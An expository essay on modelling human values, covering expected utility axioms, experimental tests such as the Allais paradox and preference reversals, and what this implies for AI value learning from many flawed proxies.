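# Modelling human values: utility functions, fixed expectations, idealised deliberation and learning from many proxies

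## What would it mean for a person to have a utility function and credences?

A model of a person's values is a description of what that person cares about, exact enough for someone else to use in calculations. Economists use such models to forecast what people will buy or insure. Philosophers use them to work out what it takes to choose rationally, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want one that a machine could act on. Most of these models come from decision theory, the study of how choices relate to wants and beliefs. Its standard version, expected utility theory, describes a person with two sets of numbers. Utilities measure how much she wants each possible outcome, and credences measure how strongly she believes that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

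The idea grew out of gambling. Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory* that Pascal and Fermat discussed in 1654 how a gambler might maximise an expected value, which Pascal took to be money. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with utility, partly because extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. Early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham thought of utility as pleasure. Most decision theorists now treat it as a measure of preference, so a person who wants her child to do well at her own expense has a utility function like anyone else's.

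### Taking an umbrella

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a small example. Someone is about to go for a long walk and wonders whether to bring an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Being dry with her hands free has a utility of 10 for her, being dry but lugging an umbrella has 5, and getting wet has 0. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the ways the world might be, of the credence in each multiplied by the utility of what would follow:

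EU(act) = Σ credence(state) × utility(outcome of the act in that state)

If she takes the umbrella, she ends up dry and encumbered whatever the weather, so her expected utility is 5. If she leaves it at home, her expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so she should now leave it. A ranking alone therefore can't settle a risky choice. The numbers must also show how far apart the outcomes are, and it isn't obvious what "far apart" means when we're measuring how much someone wants something.

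Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences over lotteries to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We vary the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 3/4; if they have 1 and 5, Bangkok has 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so comparing two people's utility functions does not show which of them would get more out of Cardiff.

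### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The lottery method assumes that people rate lotteries by their expected utility, which a sceptic might well doubt. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to start further back, from preferences alone. They considered a person who compares lotteries with known probabilities, and laid down four axioms for her preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. She never simply lacks a view.
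- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing.

Each of these axioms is open to dispute. Many philosophers deny that preferences must be complete. They think a person need not be able to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and require only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump: someone who would swap A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A can end up with A again, but poorer. Continuity sounds wrong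 to people who say that no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death, though the same people would accept the small risk of crossing a road to pick up a $10 bill. Independence seems harmless in the abstract, but it is what lets us calculate a lottery's value by adding up the values of its prizes, each weighted by its probability.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. It is derived from her preferences, so Bangkok's utility of 3/4 summarises which trades she would accept, and we need not assume that it causes her choices.

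Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and people disagree about how much that matters. One commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objects that a theorem about known chances applies to little besides casinos. Another replies that one source of agreed chances, such as a well-tested coin, is enough, because we can compare a person's bets on anything else with her bets on the coin. In 1954, Leonard Savage instead inferred credences from preferences. On his approach, a person thinks rain is more likely than snow if she would rather stake a prize on rain. He proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms has exactly one set of credences and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The axioms cover preferences even over acts that nobody could perform.

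### Behaving as if, computing, and ought

These proofs do not show whether any actual person obeys the axioms. Someone who speaks of "the human utility function" might mean that people choose as if they were maximising expected utility, that something in their brains computes it, or that they ought to maximise it. People on both sides often confuse these claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

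The as-if claim is the least ambitious. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2015), economists typically regard utilities and credences as mere representations of preferences, while philosophers typically regard them as psychologically real. On the economists' reading, the numbers only have to match the choices, and this test can be too easy to pass. Suppose that someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, which violates transitivity. If we relabel a as two outcomes, "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c", the preferences no longer form a cycle. If such relabelling is always allowed, no behaviour could count against the claim. Thoma describes several rules for restricting it. John Broome's rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. This seems sensible, but whoever applies the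 rule needs a view about which differences a person may reasonably care about before starting to measure what she cares about.

The psychological claim needs more than a good fit with behaviour. It also needs the premise that anyone who can be described as maximising expected utility really has the credences and utilities in that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on expected utility calls this the "Reality Condition". Critics point out that anyone who can be described this way can also be described as having credences that break the laws of probability and as maximising something other than expected utility, and that both descriptions yield the same choices. So a defender needs another kind of evidence, which might come from neuroscience.

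The evidence there is mixed. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) surveys work in which the same few brain regions appear to encode the subjective value of money, tastes, smells, attractive faces and natural scenes, as if on one scale. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, tested that axiom directly on two male macaques. They ranked three gambles, mixed the best with the worst, and looked for the mixture that a monkey found as good as the middle one. The monkeys' choices were consistent with the axiom. Amygdala neurons responded to cues about a reward's probability and size in a way that matched each animal's preferences, and responded equally to options between which the animal was indifferent.

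On the other side, Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, gave monkeys options with several attributes, each shown as a separate cue, and tracked the animals' eyes. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encoded the value of whichever attribute a monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. That looks more like comparing features one at a time than comparing totals. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defends a single scale against such doubts, with refinements such as the suggestion that a common currency might operate during learning as well as at the moment of decision. A systematic review from August 2026, *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, still lists as unresolved whether choice always requires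 an integrated value. Even the results most favourable to a single scale concern rewards that a laboratory can hand out, whereas a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense would also have to cover careers, friendships and what happens after one's death.

The normative claim, that people ought to maximise expected utility, could be true even if the other two claims are false. Expected utility theory makes wrong predictions about many real choices, but this does not settle how people should choose, just as common mistakes in arithmetic do not settle what 7 × 8 is. Besides the money pump, defenders of the normative claim argue that over many similar, independent gambles, the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected one. This argument is weaker for choices that people make only a few times, such as choosing a career or a spouse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia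 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns how to choose the means to one's ends. It faces four main challenges: infinite value, goods that have no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

The meaning of the "ought" depends on what utilities are. On the psychological reading, they are strengths of desire, and "maximise expected utility" is advice that a person can follow or ignore. On the behavioural reading, they only summarise preferences. Thoma observes that the advice then means only "have preferences that obey the axioms", because a person who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximise. Neither reading involves judging the ends themselves, so a consistent miser or sadist meets the standard. The dispute over the two readings continues. Okasha argues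 that the psychological reading is better for describing people and that the behavioural one is indispensable for norms. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should adopt the economists' behavioural reading of preference.

### What a model of someone's values is for

How much of this matters depends on what the model is used for. An insurer predicting how many people will buy a policy needs only the as-if claim to be roughly true. Someone judging what would be good for a person needs a further premise, that getting what she prefers is good for her. Someone who acts on her behalf, such as a trustee, can also use the model as a target, and so can a machine.

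Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers tend to use utility functions to describe how people behave, to define rational agency and to specify a machine's goal. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah named the most demanding version of this idea, in which a system would learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximise it. The approach is ambitious because it aims to go beyond imitation. A perfect imitator would do about as well as the person it copies, whereas a system with a correct account of what she cares about could achieve it better than she could. An incorrect account would be dangerous because the system would pursue the errors just as capably.

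A proxy is something measurable or definable that stands in for a person's values, such as her choices, her statements or the conclusions she would supposedly reach later. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many designers of recommender systems aim to show each user the item she is most likely to engage with, and presume that this is the item she finds most rewarding. That presumption may be fair for a list of ten films, but it becomes less reliable as the system gets better at finding whatever keeps her clicking.

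Learning from data may not escape the problem. A commenter on Shah's post objected that many goals are consistent with the same behaviour, so somebody has to specify how to interpret the data, and will get it wrong much as people get written-down goals wrong. Shah replied that the next posts in his series would make almost the same points. He thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

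### Four candidates and a distinction

In November 2020 Abram Demski, who works on decision theory and AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people really want), described four ways of saying what a person's values are and criticised each in a line or two.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function. He finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions, as in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where an expectation is a sense of how good things will be if a given proposition is true. But nobody has every proposition in their head at once, and it would be difficult to say exactly which neural signals are the expectations. One might instead define a person's values as what they would think after a really long time to consider the question, but people who think for too long might go mad or undergo value drift, a change in their values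 that they would not count as learning or improvement. The last option is what they would think after an hour with access to HCH, an imagined tree of people in which each answers a question with the help of copies who answer parts of it. That depends on how well a person can use such help to speed up philosophical progress, and Demski thinks this ability is limited.

These are assertions more than arguments, and they differ in kind. The doubt about utility functions concerns what people *have*, so it bears mainly on the psychological claim rather than the normative one. Demski does not oppose expected utility in general. In an earlier post, *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he stays close to the standard theory and attacks one view of it, which he calls reductive utility. The complaint about long reflection and HCH is that a person could go through the whole procedure and still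 reach the wrong answer. But if the procedure was supposed to define the right answer, it is unclear what standard would make its answer wrong.

Demski's reply depends on a distinction between descriptive and normative notions of values. On the descriptive notion, a person's values are a matter of fact, such as what she would actually do in various situations or how the reward systems in her brain work. On the normative notion, no such fact settles what her values are. Any particular judgement about them can be changed through a process of revision, including judgements about what makes a revision legitimate. For example, a smoker may wish that he did not want cigarettes. His smoking, his craving and his saying that he wants to stop are all descriptive facts. The normative question is which of these he should go by, and he may also be unsure how to decide that.

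In expected utility theory, "normative" means keeping one's preferences consistent. Demski uses "normativity" more broadly, for everything that bears on what one should do and think, including how to judge one's own standards. He worries that many approaches to value learning treat a single proxy, such as what people say or choose, as final, which amounts to learning the descriptive notion. He would rather have a system learn from many flawed proxies and people's criticisms of them.

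## Do people choose as if they had a utility function?

The as-if claim is the easiest of the three to test, because the axioms of expected utility theory rule out some combinations of choices. If someone makes one of those combinations and it reflects her preferences, no assignment of utilities can fit them. Economists and psychologists have looked for such people since the 1950s and have found many, although the number depends a lot on how they ask the questions.

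### Allais's two choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known test in 1953, using amounts in francs. In the dollar version that later experimenters used, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

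Many people take the sure million and then the 10% chance of $5 million. Both choices sound sensible. Taking the sure million avoids the risk of going home with nothing. In the second choice, you will probably go home with nothing anyway, so it seems worth giving up one percentage point of your chance of winning for another $4 million.

Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. If she maximises expected utility, taking the sure million implies

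u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million implies

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides gives

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

So 0.11u(1) would have to be both greater and less than the same number. This contradiction arises whatever utilities she assigns, so supposing that she hates risk or has little use for a fifth million doesn't remove it.

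It is easier to see what has gone wrong if we imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| Gamble | $1M | nothing | $5M |
| 11% chance of $1M | nothing | $1M | $1M |
| 10% chance of $5M | nothing | nothing | $5M |

In each question, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option she picks, and the choice over the other eleven is the same in both questions. The independence axiom requires her to ignore the first 89 tickets, but people who show Allais's pattern evidently take them into account.

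Allais did not think these people were making a mistake. Mongin (2017) distinguishes Allais's argument, which was about how it is rational to choose, from decision theorists' use of the paradox since the late 1970s as evidence that expected utility theory misdescribes how people choose. The rest of this section is about this later use.

### How often people show the pattern

*On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) pooled 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". The figures below come from its dataset. John Conlisk ran three versions on students, Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller compared students with a representative sample of the Dutch public, and Aurélien Baillon and colleagues used less lopsided odds. "Consistent" means choosing the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

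| Version | People | Consistent | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, Allais's prizes, imaginary | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, same prizes, gambles split into stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, large imaginary prizes | 401 | 50.6% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public, small real prizes | 524 | 74.4% | 18.5% | 7.1% |
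| Huck and Müller, students, small real prizes | 74 | 91.9% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

The 91.9% supports expected utility theory, but the 49.6% in the first row does not, because someone who flipped a coin for each question would be consistent half the time. Blavatskyy and colleagues remark that any theory that explains the choices of nine people in ten is remarkably successful.

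Their analysis also shows that the pattern is more common with imaginary money, large prizes, a middle prize close to the top one, and gambles presented as plain lists of probabilities. The reverse pattern tends to appear when the probability taken from the middle prize is divided differently. Allais moved ten percentage points to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When the split is even, people who violate the theory more often do so in the reverse direction.

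I don't think this shows that the paradox is an artefact of silly questions. Larger prizes make it more common even when the money is real, and we would most like a model of someone's values for large decisions, whose stakes are too expensive to reproduce properly in an experiment.

Much of the older evidence also comes from a narrow range of questions. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found that 34 of the 81 experiments used Allais's own probabilities. The Allais pattern was 17 percentage points more common than its reverse in those 34, but 3 points less common in the other 47. They then ran an online experiment with 2,102 people and 20 combinations of probabilities. Each participant stated how large a prize would have to be to make one option as good as another. The average answers showed the Allais pattern when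 the probabilities were close to Allais's own, but a pronounced reverse pattern over much of the remaining range.

People also liked mixtures of options. Suppose the options are $27 for certain and a 90% chance of $35. A mixture of the two might give a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing. Anyone who maximises expected utility must rank the mixture between the two original options or be indifferent among all three, but participants on average put a premium on mixing. The new results are evidence against treating Allais's pattern as a general law of human preference, but they also conflict with expected utility theory, because the reverse pattern violates independence too.

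### Could people just be making errors?

People often answer the same question differently when asked it again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose one gamble from each of 18 pairs, 11 times per pair. On the pairs used in the main test, the students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, and every student changed their answer at least once. A credible as-if model therefore has to allow for error in people's choices.

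The usual way to make room is to suppose that people tend to choose what has more expected utility, but slip more often when the options are close. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the version most common in machine learning is Boltzmann rationality:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows her choices approach perfect consistency. This model is sensible in many ways. People make more errors when options are close in value, and the same formula can describe what someone does, which of two options she says she prefers, and even what she says in words.

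It can also produce something like Allais's paradox even when a person's underlying preferences satisfy independence. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The second choice divides every chance of winning in the first by four, so an expected utility maximiser who takes the sure $3,000 must also take the 25% chance. People often don't, and economists call this the common ratio effect. But dividing the probabilities by four also divides the gap in expected utility between the options by four. Suppose that β times the gap is 2 for the first choice and therefore 0.5 for the second. Then the person takes the sure $3,000 88% of the time, but takes the 25% chance only 62% of the time. If her errors are independent, she shows the common ratio effect on 33%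 of occasions and its reverse on only 7%, so an experimenter who counted these patterns would wrongly report a systematic violation of independence.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this trap by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices. They found no systematic preference of the kind the common ratio effect suggests. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations can also mislead, and propose a stricter test on choices. They look for cases where the majority switches sides between the two questions, because the error-prone person in my example still picks the better option more than half the time in both. Of 143 earlier experiments on the common ratio effect, 41%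 pass this test and 7% show a switch the other way. In the 2024 data, both figures are 10%, which again suggests that the choice of probabilities matters a lot.

However, a majority can switch sides without any individual meaning to. McGranaghan and colleagues point out that this can happen when people all maximise expected utility but have different tastes and make errors. Avoiding this problem requires observing individuals' choices.

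To test whether errors could explain violations of expected utility, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues repeated every question 11 times and timed the answers, since people take longer over close calls. They counted a student as preferring one option only if, for every time limit, she had chosen it at least as often as the other within that limit. When this holds, no combination of utilities and errors from a very broad class can explain the data unless she really prefers that option. The test identified a preference in 89% of cases. In one set of common ratio questions, 61% of students preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% did when the safer one was certain. Allais's own pattern held up in two of three sets of questions. The participants were young people choosing over modest sums, and the test can only put a lower limit on the number of violations. Still, errors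 seem unlikely to explain all of these results.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, is an attempt to correct expected utility theory with two main changes. In this theory, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, with losses weighing more than equal gains, and they multiply these values by decision weights w instead of by probabilities.

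The weights accommodate the Allais paradox. If winning nothing has a value of zero, taking the sure million implies that v(1) > w(0.89)v(1) + w(0.10)v(5). Taking the 10% chance of $5 million implies that w(0.10)v(5) > w(0.11)v(1). Both inequalities can hold as long as w(0.89) + w(0.11) is less than 1, meaning that people treat an 89% chance and an 11% chance as adding up to less than a certainty.

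In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the original questions to about 4,100 people in 19 countries. The results held up for 94% of the questions, though some effects were weaker. This is an impressive replication, but it shows only that people still answer those questions in the same way, and the theory was meant to cover other choices too. The 2026 experiment gave the theory less support. The most common individual pattern combined a common ratio effect, a reversed Allais effect and a preference for mixtures. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility theory, including the standard versions of prospect theory, allows all three together. Even this pattern accounted for only 15% of observations, so there may be no single formula that fits everyone.

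Prospect theory is also hard to use for working out what a person cares about. Someone who starts with $1,000 and gains $500 ends up with as much as someone who starts with $2,000 and loses $500, but in prospect theory the first event is good and the second is bad. That may accurately describe how people react, but we can't use it to work out how much a person values having $1,500 until we decide where she started, and a clever description can often change that starting point.

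### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Allais's pattern leaves open the possibility that people have stable preferences of an unusual shape. Another line of experiments casts doubt on the stability. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets like this one:

- A safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
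- A long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 male students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% never made it. Indifference doesn't seem to explain the reversals, because students who reversed had rated their preferences no weaker than the other students had.

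Nobody gambled in that experiment, but in a later one 14 men played for money. They made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their previous answers. After choosing the safe bet, they still asked a higher price for the long shot 56% of the time, and they made the opposite reversal after 11% of their long-shot choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also report reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

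Lichtenstein interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. When asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said "Yeah." If he would also buy at those prices, someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. They would make 150 points and could then repeat the trades.

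In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott designed a set of experiments to discredit the finding of preference reversals as it applied to economics. Collins and James (2015) report that the reversals survived all of Grether and Plott's variations. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) studied incentives, repetition and feedback, both inside and outside markets, and made reversals less frequent. Practice evidently helps, but this is less reassuring for decisions that people get little chance to practise, such as choosing a career.

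Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman conclude in *The causes of preference reversal* that people reverse their preferences mainly because they overprice long shots. When people have to answer in dollars, they give more weight to the dollar prize than they do when choosing between bets. In the 1971 experiment, people asked on average $3.56 more for a long shot than its expected payout, and 7 cents less for a safe bet. On this account, people need not have circular preferences. They rank the bets one way when they choose and another way when they set prices, but utility theory requires the two rankings to agree.

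### Do people's preferences go in circles?

Circular preferences would be worse for the as-if claim, because a person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no ranking of any kind. In 1969 Tversky reported finding such people. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The odds of neighbouring gambles differ so little that a person might choose the bigger prize, but the odds of the first and last differ so noticeably that the same person might choose the better odds, completing a circle.

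People's choices vary from one occasion to the next, so Tversky asked each person the same questions many times and looked at which option they picked most often. He reasoned that someone who usually picks a over b and usually picks b over c should usually pick a over c. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and some of his subjects violated it.

But a person can fail this test even if her preferences are consistent on each occasion and only change between occasions. Suppose she ranks the options a, b, c on a third of days, b, c, a on another third, and c, a, b on the rest. She then picks a over b two thirds of the time, b over c two thirds of the time, and c over a two thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, so she fails the test. A fairer test is to add the three proportions. If she has a strict ranking on every occasion, the total must lie between 1 and 2. Her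 total is 2, so she passes, whereas someone who always chose a over b, b over c, and c over a would score 3.

In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober used models of this kind to reanalyse Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of the data sets cited as evidence of circular preferences were consistent with orderly ones. *Risky decision making* reports that several later attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment did not reproduce his pattern.

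Researchers still disagree about how far people's preferences are transitive. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices were circular, as predicted by a simple model in which people compare prizes with prizes and odds with odds. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, disputes the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking at random for each choice. Passing the fairer test also doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive, since someone who went round the circle one way on half of days and the other way on the rest would score 1.5 and so pass. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mention that their response-time method has also found some circular preferences over gambles. I think such preferences exist but are much less common than Tversky's paper led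 people to believe, and that reversals between choosing and pricing are a more serious problem.

### Making up preferences on the spot

Many psychologists take those reversals to show that people often construct a preference when asked for one, rather than looking up one they already have. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested how this might work. People pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds get more of their attention.

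If that is right, an irrelevant starting point ought to work as well. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy things like wine and chocolates for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they asked for the most that each student would pay. Students with high digits named higher prices. Yet they also tended to price the better wine above the ordinary one, so anybody who saw only one student's prices would have found them quite reasonable. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that someone had a value in mind beforehand. (Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found much weaker effects when they ran similar experiments in 2012, so I wouldn't lean on the size of this one.)

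On a mild version of this view, people have fairly settled concerns, such as wanting money and disliking losses, and improvise only when they have to weigh one against another. On a strong version, there is little to discover before they are asked. I think the evidence favours the mild version. In the 2026 experiment, valuations strongly predicted choices, and McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflected real differences in preference and the rest was noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also hold that people construct their preferences, but out of reasons and values. Even on the mild version, though, choices and prices are different proxies for what someone wants. They can rank two bets differently, and utility theory gives us no way to tell which ranking to believe.

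### Redescribing the outcomes

Relabelling the outcomes can remove Allais's contradiction, just as it can remove a cycle from someone's preferences. Getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is surely worse than simply getting nothing, so a defender of the as-if claim can treat these as different outcomes.

Suppose nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.2. The 10% chance of $5 million is then worth 0.12, which beats 0.11 for the 11% chance of $1 million. In the other question, let r be the utility of getting nothing and regretting it. The gamble is worth 0.89 + 0.12 + 0.01r, which is less than the 1 for the sure million as long as r is below −1. So the person is consistent if the regret would lower their utility by more than winning a million would raise it, which doesn't seem unreasonable to me.

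Redescribing the outcomes removes the contradiction only if the description changes between the questions. Stecher and colleagues (2020) explain the paradox by a common aversion to receiving nothing, and report experiments that support this. But giving "nothing" a very low utility in both questions would not help, because the contradiction arises whatever u(0) is. The aversion has to depend on something else about the situation, such as whether she could have avoided the risk altogether.

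A redescription like this can be a real discovery about what someone cares about, and we can test it. If regret is the explanation, she should mind the 1% risk less when she is given the gamble without first being offered a sure million. But the redescription also creates a technical problem, because she now needs preferences about impossible lotteries. One such lottery pays "nothing after turning down a sure million" to a person who was never offered a sure million, and it isn't clear what it would mean to prefer that lottery to another.

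The bigger danger is relabelling outcomes without limit. If the description of an outcome can include everything that was on offer, the date, and which option she took, we can give a utility of 1 to each outcome she actually chooses and 0 to all the others. She then maximises utility, but so does the student who sold his bets at a loss, and so does someone who picks by flipping a coin, so fitting her choices this way tells us nothing about her. Allowing any errors we like causes the same problem. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that a test which tolerates arbitrary noise has little power to detect violations.

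The all-purpose utility function also cannot predict her next choice. That choice will involve a new date and a new set of options, so its outcomes have no utilities until she has chosen. Anyone who wants to predict her choices, or make them for her, needs to know beforehand what she would want.

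## Is there a utility function beneath people's mistakes?

An economist could accept all these experimental results and still think people have utility functions. Perhaps everyone has consistent preferences, and people contradict themselves only when they are rushed, tempted or confused by a question. A utility function would then describe what a person would choose if nothing interfered.

Sometimes this is plainly correct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, mention energy companies that sell the same product under different tariffs. Customers often miss the cheapest one when the tariffs are complicated, and it would be odd to infer that they prefer to pay more.

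In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to more than double its value, so there is probably a mistake somewhere. It is harder to tell which price is wrong than to identify the energy customers' mistake, because tariffs can be ranked from cheap to expensive, while a mug and a sum of money can be ranked only by what each student wants.

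### Removing the mistakes

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge what makes people better off while accepting that they often choose inconsistently. Much of it relies on what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification, or working out what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned properly. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made the approach famous, compare people's actual decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

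Infante and colleagues describe a more cautious method, proposed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It separates the objects on offer from the circumstances of the choice, such as how a cafeteria arranges its food. If Joe takes fruit over stale bread wherever the cafeteria puts them, the method ranks fruit above stale bread for him. If he takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front, it leaves those two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel then discard choices that people made when something impaired their attention, their reasoning or their ability to carry out a decision. So if Joe took the cake only because a pillar hid the fruit, the method ignores that choice and ranks fruit above cake. But if he saw both foods clearly both times, neither choice is discarded, and cake and fruit remain unranked.

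Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker wanted a complete answer for cases such as that of a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. They suggest fitting prospect theory to the answers, then removing its decision weights and its extra weight on losses. The doctor can act on the utility function that remains.

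It is hard to see what mistake this corrects. Someone who shows Allais's pattern treats the step from a 99% chance to certainty as bigger than the step from 10% to 11%. She knows the probabilities, because the experimenter has told her what they are. She would be making a mistake if she were trying to calculate expected utilities and had put in the wrong numbers, but Infante and colleagues think it very implausible that people choose this way.

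### Joe and SuperReasoner

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification implicitly models a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it bad information or fails to carry out its decisions. They object that nobody has identified a psychological process that would produce those preferences. People may have a fast, automatic system of thought and a slow, reflective one, but this doesn't show that such a process exists. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help the fast one with difficult problems, so it need not be able to make consistent decisions by itself.

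They imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a computer's memory. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts settle which is better for him overall, he takes the same food wherever the cafeteria puts it. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, as Joe does, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. If we insisted that a rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would then have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, which would tell us very little about what Joe wanted all along.

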